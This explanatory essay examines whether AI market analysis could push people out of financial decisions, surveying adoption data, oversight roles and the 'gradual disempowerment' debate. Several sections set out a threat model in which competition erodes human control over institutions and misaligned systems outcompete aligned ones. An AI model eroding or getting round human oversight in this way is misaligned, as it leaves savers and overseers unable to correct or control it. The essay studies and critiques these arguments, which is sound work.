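# AI and human control of financial decisions: whether better market analysis would crowd people out, and what safeguards are proposed

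## Who makes financial decisions, and what AI does in finance today

Financial governance means making and checking decisions about money. Computers have been used in it for decades, mostly to calculate and to carry out orders. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, banks, fund managers and regulators have also adopted a newer kind of artificial intelligence (AI), which can summarise company filings, compare investments and in some cases act on the result. If such systems come to analyse markets better and faster than people, firms that let them decide might outperform firms that wait for a person, and people might lose control of trading, investment and the running of companies. How likely that is depends a good deal on the decision and on who makes it now.

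### Three levels of decision

The lowest-level financial decisions concern trades and portfolios, such as a pension fund manager's decision to sell £50 million of shares in a carmaker. Funds make such decisions every day, can usually reverse them at some cost, and learn fairly soon whether the price moved in their favour.

Company boards and executives are the next level. The carmaker's directors vote on whether to buy a battery producer for £2 billion. A board may face such a vote once in several years, cannot easily undo the purchase, and may still be arguing about its merits a decade later.

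Public supervisors, such as central banks and securities regulators, oversee both. If the bank that lent the carmaker the £2 billion looks short of capital, its supervisor can order it to stop paying dividends until it has rebuilt that capital. The supervisor has this power by law, and answers for using it to the public and the courts rather than to shareholders.

### One trade, several hands

Identifying who made a financial decision is harder than it looks because the process has several parts: analysing the situation, recommending a course, deciding, executing the decision and answering for the result. In the sale of the carmaker's shares, different parties can handle different parts. A statistical model forecasts weak profits, and an analyst reads the forecast and recommends selling. The portfolio manager decides to sell and passes the order to a broker, whose computer program executes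 it.

Executing an order also involves small decisions. Selling everything at once would push the price down, so the program splits the order into many pieces and spreads them over the day. A common method aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the total value of the day's trades in a share divided by the number of shares traded. If the program expects a fifth of the day's trading to happen in the first hour, it sells a fifth of the order in that hour. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes good-practice standards for wholesale markets, describes a version in which an AI model forecasts price and volume while ordinary code splits and schedules the order. In other systems, an AI-based router also picks the trading venue for each piece. Separate controls, which firms keep outside the AI model, then block any order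 that breaches limits on price or size.

So a person decided to sell, but nobody chose the time or price of each sale. The fund manager is accountable to the pension savers for the decision, and the broker is accountable for its program. FMSB holds that human coders, traders and managers must remain accountable for what a machine does in the market, as they are for manual trades. The manager has delegated the execution. Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide or act, rather than asking it for advice.

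### Five roles for the person

Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms in the UK behave. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published in July 2026, sets out five roles that a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. This scale helps to describe how far delegation has gone. The review concerns retail customers; the last column of the table extends each role to the pension fund.

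| Role of the person | Division of work | Retail example from Mills | Parallel case at a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps on demand with a defined task | AI summarises the terms of a product | The manager has AI summarise the carmaker's annual report |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | A saver and AI compare savings products and refine the search | The manager and AI build a profit forecast and revise it together |
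| Consultant | AI leads; the person gives guidance | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | AI proposes a new portfolio and asks how much risk is acceptable |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts an action; the person authorises key steps | AI prepares an application or transfer for sign-off | AI drafts the sell order and the manager approves it |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within limits set in advance; the person monitors | AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review | AI buys and sells within a risk limit while the manager watches |

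The middle role, "consultant", is the least settled part of the scale. In the fuller version of the scale, the AI consults the person, while in Mills's own summary the AI recommends and the person decides. The last two roles, approver and observer, match terms used throughout the debate. An approver is a human in the loop, who must approve each AI decision before it takes effect. An observer is a human on the loop, who watches a system that acts by itself and can step in.

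Mills thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous, though accountability gets harder to trace the further a system moves along the scale. The scale applies to tasks rather than to firms or people, so in the carmaker sale the same manager could be an operator of the research tool and an observer of the execution program.

### Four kinds of system

People use "AI" for at least four kinds of software in finance, and much confusion about autonomy comes from running them together.

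A rule-based trading program follows instructions that a person wrote in full, such as to sell 1,000 shares if the price falls 2% below yesterday's close. It has no discretion, but it can be extremely fast. A machine-learning model instead derives statistical patterns from past data. Developers give it examples with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes. In trading, it typically forecasts price, volume or volatility. Both kinds of program are used in algorithmic trading, in which a program sets the timing, price or size of orders. Practitioners disagree about which of these programs count as AI, and FMSB notes that some would exclude machine learning.

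A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can turn an earnings call, a news feed or a 300-page prospectus into a summary or an argument in ordinary language. LLMs are the best-known form of generative AI, the class of models that produce new text, images or code. An LLM by itself only produces an output, and someone else has to act on it.

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around an LLM, that plans and carries out a chain of actions towards a goal. An agent told to cut a fund's exposure to carmakers to 5% might look up the holdings, search for recent news, compare ways of selling, prepare the orders and revise the plan when the price moves. *GenAI*, from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, defines agents by their ability to act towards a goal without predefined rules, which separates them from older trading programs. Mills observes that vendors now apply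 "agentic" to rules-based workflows with little real autonomy.

Rule-based trading programs can already send thousands of orders without a person reviewing or approving them. An AI agent has more freedom to choose how it reaches its goal, which makes its behavior harder to specify in advance.

### How far adoption has gone

The most widely quoted figure on AI agents comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), in which 52% of financial firms surveyed reported "active adoption" of agentic AI. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators.

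The Centre sorts adoption into four stages (exploring, piloting, scaling and transforming) and counts firms at any stage from piloting onwards as active. Firms running pilots made up 29 percentage points of the 52%, and firms that had gone further made up the other 23. The Centre's glossary names the stages without defining them, so respondents had to judge where a pilot ended. The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "already experimenting", which is more accurate than "adopting".

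The results also call for care because participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and over a third had fewer than 50 employees. Fintechs, which are young technology-based firms, reported more use of agents than traditional institutions (57% against 45%). The 23% is in line with a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, cited by the Centre, in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. However, NVIDIA has an obvious interest in the subject. Most importantly, a firm counts as an adopter if it uses agents anywhere, so the 52% is very weak evidence of who decides on trades or investments.

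The Centre's figures on particular uses are more helpful, although they cover all types of AI. The most common uses at the pilot stage or beyond were internal: process automation (79% of firms), data visualisation (75%) and software engineering (75%). Among fintechs, 69% were at least piloting AI for investment research and 40% for trading and portfolio work. Among traditional institutions, the shares were 49% and 42%.

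The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a similar pattern across sectors in its June draft guidance for firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It says banks are moving quickly to use AI in fraud detection, document handling and internal controls, but are more cautious about core financial decisions. Insurers increasingly use AI in claims and underwriting, and payment companies in identity checks. Systematic trading firms and large asset managers adopted machine learning early, to optimise portfolios and analyse unusual data sources.

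In one of the FSB's case studies, an agent at a large international bank monitors payments for new patterns of fraud and proposes detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect, which makes them approvers on Mills's scale. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses in the first half of its 2026 financial year. The bank has given the agent considerable initiative, though in a task where mistakes are mostly easy to correct.

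In trading, firms have so far kept the newer systems to research and preparation. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading. It describes banks and brokers that give traders AI assistants to compare hedging strategies or run statistical analyses, and firms that are exploring agents to scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. FMSB reports that AI in trading is most commonly used to produce an input, such as a price forecast, for a larger conventional system, and that no trading system operates with full autonomy. The FSB cites the FMSB on this point, so the two findings are not independent, and the FMSB based its account on discussions with its own members. "Full autonomy" is also a demanding standard, because a trader can meet the FMSB's condition of human oversight by supervising a running algorithm without approving any individual orders.

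In retail trading, the broker ThinkMarkets offers an agent that can place trades but cannot touch client funds, according to the trade publication Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked AI vendors for the most autonomous mode their products allow, 26% said that the AI acts while a person can intervene, and another 24% said that it acts entirely by itself. Customers may well use the products in less autonomous modes.

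Supervisors are behind the firms they oversee in adopting AI. In the same survey, 28% of regulators reported piloting or using AI agents, and 31% were piloting or had deployed some form of AI to watch markets for misconduct. Almost half were still exploring AI in general or had not engaged with it.

All of these figures date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the trend since then has been towards more delegation. The committee responsible for UK financial stability warned in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that risks could rise rapidly as firms expand their use of advanced AI, and it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. By October the FSB was citing financial institutions' growing interest in agents as a reason to strengthen its final guidance, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog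 calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

### What "crowding out" can mean

Crowding out means that people lose real influence over a decision because leaving it to AI is more profitable. It can happen in three ways, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

AI crowds people out most plainly when it takes their jobs, as when a pension fund dismisses its portfolio manager and lets a system trade. Such losses would eventually show up in staff numbers, but so far there is little sign of them. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 13% of firms had seen AI reduce jobs over the previous three years, and the same share had seen it add them. By 2030, 24% expect a net loss of roles in the industry and 10% expect a net gain. But most of those jobs involve no authority over money, so the totals would barely change if a few hundred people who do have it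 lost their posts.

A person can also keep their position but lose influence over decisions. For example, the manager might have to approve 300 AI-drafted orders a day, with a few seconds for each, and never reject one. The manager would still formally be in the loop but would lack meaningful control, which requires the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and some sign that the person occasionally does. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), practitioners in the group noted that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents.

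A person may also keep real influence but over fewer decisions. For example, a manager sets the risk limit and the list of permitted shares, and an AI system picks the trades. It is debatable whether this counts as crowding out. A risk limit can matter more than any single trade, and a manager freed from routine orders may think harder about it. But if the manager also accepts an AI's recommended limit without checking it, the manager has very little influence left.

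Some expect competition to push people out of financial decisions, because firms that wait for human judgement would earn less than firms that do not. Others think people would hand over analysis and execution but keep the most important decisions, such as goals, risk limits and large commitments. A third group expects people to stay in charge in name only, approving choices that they no longer have the time or knowledge to change.

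## The argument that competition would push people out

The view that competition would push people out of financial decisions is part of a broader argument that Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues make in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, as AI becomes a more competitive choice than people for almost every role in them, including decision-making. They describe firms and governments handing power to AI one task at a time, each for a sensible reason, rather than AI seizing it, as in most stories about losing control of AI. Firms and governments that refuse lose ground to those that agree.

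The authors fear that the process could end in human extinction or something like it. Their claim about economic decisions is much more modest, and a reader could accept it and reject the rest.

### From better analysis to lost control

For a fund manager, the economic argument comes down to five premises:

1. AI analyses markets better than people do, or soon will.
2. A firm that lets AI decide earns more than one that only takes its advice.
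3. Clients and investors move their money towards the firms that earn more, so the rest have to copy them or shrink.
4. As AI improves, having a person check its decisions costs more than the checks save.
5. Firms that stop using human judgement lose the skills and staff they would need to go back.

Investment trials can test whether AI's analysis is better, but better analysis alone would displace few managers. A manager could read the AI's forecast and then decide, as managers have long done with analysts' forecasts. The argument therefore holds only if letting AI make the decisions works better than using it as an adviser. Zvi Mowshowitz, defending the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writes that the paper assumes this without stating it. On this assumption, systems would increasingly act without an owner's direct control because that is more efficient, and anyone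 who insisted on control would lose to someone who did not.

Mowshowitz was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people and thought they would keep checking one another. But the argument applies equally to systems that compete with each other and do exactly what their users ask, so it doesn't depend on collusion.

A better objection is that delegation can lose money. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for management decisions, cites a result from economics that handing a decision to a better-informed agent is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to one's own. Suppose a pension fund wants steady returns over 40 years. A system trained on quarterly profits may take risks that look good for decades and then cause large losses, in which case the fund would have done better to keep the decision.

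One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on Tom Davidson's critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). AI researchers call a system aligned if it does what its developers or users want. The author expects aligned systems to perform so much worse than less aligned ones that competition will keep firms from using them, even once they exist. That could well happen where profits come long before the damage. However, the prediction concerns technology that does not exist yet, and a firm that had lost heavily because of a misaligned system would have good reason to pay for a better one.

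Formal models offer limited support for the idea that those who delegate decisions do better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a model from evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Players could act for themselves or choose a pre-defined agent to act for them, and choosing the agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. But the players faced a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group has to contribute enough to a common pot to avert a shared loss, and this is very different from the position of funds that compete for the same profit.

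*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that unaided humans will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants distort their users' values or beliefs about the world, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from what people want even though people still hold the jobs. The study also warns against treating all deference as a loss of control. A manager who accepts a better forecast but still decides what to do with the money has given up very little control.

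### Why institutions might stop serving people

The five premises explain how people would lose control of decisions. To explain why this would matter to anyone besides the former decision-makers, Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions serve people partly because they cannot run without them. People control institutions explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, for example, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and thought. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

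A bank that wants to push unsuitable loans on its customers needs hundreds of employees to sell them, and any of those employees can refuse, resign or call a journalist. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, so nobody would think to replace it if software took over the selling. The bank would still have to obey the law, but it would no longer face a restraint that works even where the law is weak.

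Finance fits the claim less well, though, because most financial firms need the public's money rather than its labour. A pension fund that had dismissed all its analysts would still need contributions. Savers would keep that leverage as long as they had something to save. Most people save out of wages, so the claim is much stronger if AI also takes most paid work, as the authors expect, than if it only takes over the management of money.

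### What a ten-minute review costs

How much a firm gains by leaving the person out depends heavily on how long its information stays valuable. In an invented example, a fund's AI finds a signal that would earn £50,000 on a £50 million order, or 10 basis points (0.1%), if the fund trades at once. Other traders are finding the same pattern, and the remaining profit halves every 5 minutes as they act on it.

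If a person takes 10 minutes to review the order, the profit halves twice, to 2.5 basis points, or £12,500. The delay costs 7.5 basis points, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents losses greater than that on the average order. If the reviewer catches one bad order in a hundred, each catch has to save at least 7.5% of the order's value, or £3.75 million. Few errors cost that much, and the fund's automatic limits on price and size should already stop many of the ones that do.

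In general, a signal worth V that halves every h minutes is worth V × 2^(−d/h) after a delay of d minutes. The delay therefore costs V × (1 − 2^(−d/h)), to which the firm must add the reviewer's pay. For the same order and the same 10 minutes, the cost falls quickly as the signal lasts longer:

| Profit halves every | Cost of the delay in basis points | Cost on a £50 million order |
|---|---|---|
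| 5 minutes | 7.5 | £37,500 |
| 1 hour | 1.1 | about £5,500 |
| 1 day | 0.05 | about £240 |
| 60 days | 0.0008 | about £4 |

With a 60-day signal, the fund would probably spend more on the reviewer's pay for those 10 minutes than it would lose from the delay. The need for speed is therefore a strong reason for a firm to remove people from fast trading, but it is almost no reason to remove them from slow investing.

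This result depends on competitors, who shorten a signal's half-life by taking much of the profit. If every fund reviewed its orders for 10 minutes, each would lose less by waiting. But as more funds stop reviewing, a signal that used to last a day may last an hour, and the pressure to drop human review spreads to trades that were once slow enough for it. This helps explain why the authors' remedies include regulation to require human oversight, which would also bind a firm's rivals.

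However, testing a strategy and setting its limits beforehand does not delay orders. In Mills's terms, speed turns the manager from an approver into an observer, but the example does not show why the manager would also lose control of the limits.

### Why boards need a different premise

A company's board may well take 30 days to decide on an acquisition, rather than 10 minutes. If the opportunity halved in value every 60 days, it would lose 29% of its value during those 30 days. But few acquisitions lose value that fast, and lenders, lawyers and competition authorities can spend months on a large one regardless of who did the analysis, so a board that decided in a second would save little time overall.

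Some defenders of the argument think speed will matter here too. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper's original version, one writes that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, spending hours or weeks on a real one will be "organizational suicide". That would be true of a company whose rivals could launch products, hire and sign contracts at the same speed. It is much less convincing for a decision as rare and lasting as an acquisition.

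Cost is also a weak reason to remove a board. If the carmaker's directors cost £2 million a year (another invented figure), that is 0.1% of the £2 billion they might spend on the battery producer. A bank that decides on thousands of small loans could save far more by dropping human review, because the reviewer's time is a large part of the cost of each decision.

The threat to boards is more serious on the quality of decisions than on speed or cost. Suppose an AI would get 70 of 100 acquisition decisions right, and a board overrules it in 10 cases. If the AI was wrong in 4 of those 10, the board corrects 4 mistakes and makes 6 new ones, leaving 68 decisions right. The shareholders would have done better without the board's judgement, even if the board caused no delay and cost nothing.

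However, the shareholders would have to know this, and they would struggle to learn it from real acquisitions. A company makes few of them, the results take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Nobody could detect a difference of 2 in 100 in any one company's record. Investors can punish a slow trading desk within weeks, but a board's shortfall would be hard to punish because they could not measure it. Competition might still work through imitation, if executives came to believe that AI-run companies were better run, but the pressure would be much weaker than in the trading example.

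### Whether owners would still be in charge

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own the capital. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear and the income would go to the owners, who could have AI invest it for them. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything, because an owner can stay competitive by letting a system make as much money as possible and never checking on it. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding extreme power, which is bad but different from everyone losing power.

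This is a somewhat persuasive answer to the authors' fears about humanity, but it concedes a great deal about who makes financial decisions. The owner in Davidson's example keeps the money but gives up every decision except the instruction to make more of it.

Kulveit replies that even the money is less safe than it looks. Owners would find it hard to hold a steady share of an economy during radical technological change. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them, and people who can no longer earn wages would depend on that state much more. Kulveit adds that money can be collected in a person's name without that person having any say over it. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had real influence over those customs and could spend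 the proceeds, but the present king cannot spend them.

Duvenaud gave Wiblin a similar example. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud also admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small income from a machine economy forever.

A commenter on Davidson's essay points out a weakness in the analogy with kings. Parliament's supporters beheaded one English king and overthrew another, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. English kings did not lose power by quietly signing whatever their officials put in front of them. The history shows that monarchs can keep their title after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they lose power without noticing.

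A critic in the LessWrong discussion argues that shareholders and board members want to keep their power and would vote accordingly. They could ask an AI system whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. Self-interest would be enough to make them do this, without coordinating with anyone.

Kulveit doubts that the people at the top have this much freedom even now, and describes the nominal head of a large organisation as often more its servant than its master. If so, an asset manager's AI would serve the firm's interest in fees and growth, whatever its directors privately wanted. Shareholders face difficulties too, because corporate governance often treats their disagreement as a disruption and has no equivalent of a loyal opposition, according to an article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025). Steve Byrnes, another participant in the debate,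 argues that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences does not add wisdom that they lack. Such an AI would help directors who care mostly about the next set of results to improve those results.

Still, owners have always depended on people they could not supervise closely. One of the paper's authors admits to knowing very little about what their own shares are doing. The critic answers that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people are happy to buy shares. I expect some of that to survive if companies delegate decisions to AI, since audits and share prices would remain, but part of it depends on managers and auditors who understand the business and can object. If AI replaced them too, shareholders would be relying on checks that had never been tested without people inside the firm.

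### Whether owners could choose slower firms

Owners who dislike AI-run funds can put their money elsewhere, and the cost may be bearable. If an AI-run fund returned 6% a year and a human-run fund 5% (invented figures again), £100 would grow over 30 years to £574 in the first and £432 in the second. The saver in the human-run fund would end up with a quarter less, which is a large loss but not a ruinous one. If the two funds started at the same size and no client ever switched, the human-run fund would still hold 43% of their combined assets.

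Lower returns alone displace a firm slowly. Clients would have to leave for it to happen quickly, and those who value human judgement can stay. But trustees and consultants choose funds for many savers, and they would have to defend a lower-earning, human-run fund to people whose pensions it had reduced. The fund's managers also cannot plan 30 years ahead if their pay depends on the assets they manage this year.

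Davidson tries to build the strongest opposing case and arrives at a similar picture. Cautious investors keep some control for a while but have to use imperfect AI to protect their share, and they become a shrinking minority as the culture around them comes to approve of handing control to AI. Davidson finds this coherent but doubts that so large a change would happen, because the few people who control the leading states and AI companies could see it coming and agree to stop. A co-author replies that any such agreement starts a quarrel over how to divide the gains, with no clearly correct answer. An agreement among thousands of competing funds would be much harder to reach and police than one among a few dozen leaders.

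### Whether a firm could take authority back

Delegating financial decisions to AI would matter much less if firms could easily reverse it. Firms already delegate to people and dismiss those who disappoint them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger at the point where people permanently lose the means to change a system's goals, rules and authority, rather than where AI takes over a task. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares an AI that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, which extend what their user can do, rather than to a sedan chair, in which others carry the user. The commenter concedes that this kind of AI is still a concept.

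A single firm whose trading system disappoints can probably switch it off and hire portfolio managers from a competitor. The whole industry could not do this if every fund had stopped training junior analysts for 15 years, because few experienced managers would be left to hire. A prudent fund might keep a small human-run portfolio as insurance, but this would cost money every year and pay out only in a crisis, and firms under competitive pressure tend to cut such expenses.

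Skills can also fade in people who keep their jobs. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares officials who rely on AI to Ming emperors who approved drafts that others had written. It describes how someone who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong bears full responsibility for ignoring it, while someone who follows it into the same loss can blame the technology. A manager therefore has little reason to disagree with the system and gets little practice at doing so, despite still having the formal power to overrule it.

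Davidson thinks that a gradual process at least gives people time to respond, because they would understand the problem far better once it had begun and could use AI to help solve it. This seems right for failures that do harm early, such as a trading system that loses money. The argument is less reassuring if the early stages are pleasant, as Duvenaud expects, with cheaper goods, better services and little pressure on anyone for a long time. For example, a pension fund would have little reason to rehire its analysts while its returns were rising and its costs were falling.

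In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most general criticism, that the original paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In its account, people hardly organise, resist or change their minds, although they have done all three in response to earlier technologies. In finance, for example, investors might blame AI for a crash, savers might withdraw their money, and a legislature might ban AI control of financial decisions. Jedlička does not estimate how strong such resistance would be, so the criticism makes the outcome less certain but does not show that people would keep control.

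Expectations could also push people out. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their deposits and so make it fail. Similarly, if enough investors became convinced that AI-run funds were bound to win, they could move their money and drive human-run funds out of business before anyone had established which were better.

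## The argument that people would keep the important decisions

Firms could use AI throughout their work and still leave the largest decisions to people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Finance* (Naqvi, 2026), a paper for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, presents this as one of four possible scenarios rather than a forecast. In this scenario, AI becomes part of research, portfolio construction and risk management, fees fall a little, and people still oversee how the money is allocated. The reasons for expecting something like this come from separate debates in economics, finance and technology policy, and they do not all support a continuing role for the same people.

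### An advantage that everyone has

The case for crowding out depends on AI-run firms earning more than their rivals, and an old argument in economics suggests that the extra profit would not last. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), model a market in which traders can pay for information about an asset's future return. On average, those who pay profit at the expense of those who do not, because they buy when the asset is underpriced and sell when it is overpriced. But their orders also move the price, which reveals part of what they know to everyone else, while random changes in supply hide the rest. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. Traders stop buying the information once it earns them no more than it costs.

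Suppose that informed firms can make a total of £100 million a year, and that the analysis costs each firm £5 million (invented figures). If 10 firms do the analysis, each earns £10 million and keeps £5 million after costs, so others join. At 20 firms, each earns £5 million, which only covers the analysis. If AI then cuts the cost to £0.5 million, the first firm to use it keeps an extra £4.5 million a year until its rivals follow. The market can now support 200 firms, each earning £0.5 million, which again only covers the analysis. In the full model, the £100 million would also shrink, because cheaper information makes prices more accurate and leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. If it fell to £40 million, the market would support 80 firms, still with no surplus.

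Competition does not help a firm whose analysis costs more. A firm that still paid £5 million a year for human analysts would earn back only £0.5 million, a loss of £4.5 million a year, whether it had 80 competitors or 200. Without a surplus, firms would also have nothing to spend on human review that does not pay for itself. Competition would therefore remove the extra profit from AI but maintain, and perhaps increase, the pressure to replace people.

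Investors do not have to pay for analysis. In the equilibrium that Grossman and Stiglitz describe, traders who buy no information do as well, after costs, as those who buy it. A pension fund could hold a broad range of shares at market prices, let others compete to correct those prices, and leave its trustees to decide how much risk the savers should take. The people at risk of being crowded out are those who sell expensive analysis, and they do not always make the important decisions.

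Some recent evidence suggests that the advantage fades. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on market design, cites Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but that returns became less predictable as more people used LLMs.

Simulated markets show a decline similar to the one *The Market Is the Reward* describes. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) trained neural networks to forecast and trade, then varied how many of them used a more powerful model. As the powerful model spread, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44%, so a firm with a weaker model still had a reason to upgrade, but a much smaller one. Investors with weak tools also learned more from the price, because it reflected analysis they could not have done themselves.

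Shimao is less encouraging about another hope, that people would stay valuable by finding facts that are not in any public record. For example, an investor might visit a supplier and discover unexpectedly strong orders. If an AI model has already inferred strong sales from published reports, the visit changes the forecast by less, and the fund trades less on it. In a test with 50 company results, GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 in response to the same hypothetical private estimate, when both models also had past share returns. The estimate therefore kept most of its influence. The visit could even become more profitable if few other investors made one, though the trip would still cost money.

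### Trades that a model fails to predict

Human judgement may be most valuable where it departs from habit. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) tested how much of fund managers' trading a fairly simple model could predict. They used the holdings of 1,706 actively managed US share funds between 1990 and 2023. This gave them about 5.4 million observations, each showing one fund's position in one company in one quarter.

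Their model was a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that processes events in order and retains some information from earlier ones. For each fund, they trained it on 20 quarters and tested it on the next eight. The inputs included the fund's past positions, its investors' deposits and withdrawals, the trades of similar funds, company characteristics and interest rates. The model predicted whether the manager would buy more of each share, sell some or keep the position within 1% of its current size. It was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action.

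The managers the model predicted least accurately performed best. Over the following four quarters, the least predictable fifth beat similar funds by 0.36%, while the most predictable fifth fell short by 0.42%. Within portfolios, the positions the model got wrong returned 7.98% a year, against 7.07% for those it got right. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the unpredictable trades are "where genuine alpha lives", meaning excess return, but that they make up a smaller share of what managers do.

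Some details fit the idea that unpredictable trades reflect careful thought. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, and so were trades in a fund's largest holdings. Managers who ran many funds at once were easier to predict, possibly because they had less time for each and relied on standard methods.

Other details fit less well. Funds with large flows of client money were also harder to predict, and a manager who sells shares because clients are withdrawing is exercising little judgement. Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, a response to an earlier draft, raises this problem and adds that managers may become unpredictable by drifting from their stated style. Reuter also points out that predicting whether someone will buy is only a first step towards predicting how much and when. A critique that Reuter requested from ChatGPT included the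 question of how much of the model's accuracy comes from correctly predicting no trading.

A larger difficulty is that Cohen and colleagues built a model to imitate managers, not to invest. An AI system that chose better shares than the manager would also fail to match the manager's trades, so the results cannot show that people have an advantage over AI in the unpredictable 29%. The study compares human managers with one another, mostly in years before LLMs existed. The advantage it found is also modest, at 0.36% a year, or roughly $2.5 million for a fund of the sample's average size, about $700 million.

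Even if the advantage is real, a firm could not simply automate the routine trades and leave the rest to a person, because the model's mistakes become visible only after the manager has traded. The model gives a probability for each possible action, so a firm might automate the trades where one action has a very high probability, but it would sometimes automate the wrong ones.

Cohen and colleagues expect the technology to make it easier to tell good managers from poor ones. Clients now struggle to distinguish routine trading from skill, so a poor manager can charge for looking busy. If clients could identify the predictable part of a manager's trading, they would pay only for the rest, and skilled managers would put more effort into the rest. They accept that managers might respond by disguising their habits. If their model is right, some managers would keep real influence, but over fewer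 decisions, and many others would do little that clients would still pay for.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

A fund manager chooses shares, but may also reassure an anxious client, question a company's directors and explain a loss to trustees. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on a job depends both on which of its tasks AI can do and on how costly it is to separate them. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone and leave the person with the other.

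Suppose a firm could save £300,000 a year by letting AI choose the shares while the manager dealt with clients (these figures are also invented). If passing information between the two caused £400,000 of delays and mistakes, the firm would keep the job whole and give the manager AI as a tool. The authors call this a strong bundle. If the delays and mistakes cost only £100,000, the bundle would be weak and the firm would split the job.

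In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes three things that make the tasks bundled into a job harder to separate. Firms often cannot tell in advance which tasks a customer will need, so a routine call about fees may turn into a difficult conversation about retirement. Doing one task can also make a person better at another. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And if something that AI drafted and a person signed goes wrong, nobody can easily measure who contributed what. "Banks, regulators, boards, and clients need someone to blame," Garicano writes.

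In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated a 94% probability of automation for accountants and auditors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that employment in these jobs will grow by 5% through 2034, while employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks will fall by 6%. Clerks mostly record transactions, which software can take over separately from other accounting work. Accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits that banks rely on. However, employment projections are weak evidence about who will make the decisions.

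Garicano's argument about authority applies more directly to boards. Contracts and procedures cannot cover every situation, so someone must have the right to decide what they leave open. That person needs information that others share only with people they trust, must face consequences for a bad decision, and must be someone whose decision the losing side will accept. If a carmaker's engineers and its finance department want the same £500 million, a better forecast may not settle who should get it. An AI system cannot lose its reputation or pay damages, and company law often bars it from sitting on a board.

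Practitioners give similar reasons, although they have an interest in the answer. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. In October, Gestión's *La IA avanza en el mercado de bonos* quoted HSBC's head of corporate and institutional banking, Michael Roberts, who thought agents could be trading bonds at Wall Street banks within a couple of years. Roberts still expected banks to need experienced traders to keep the agents under control.

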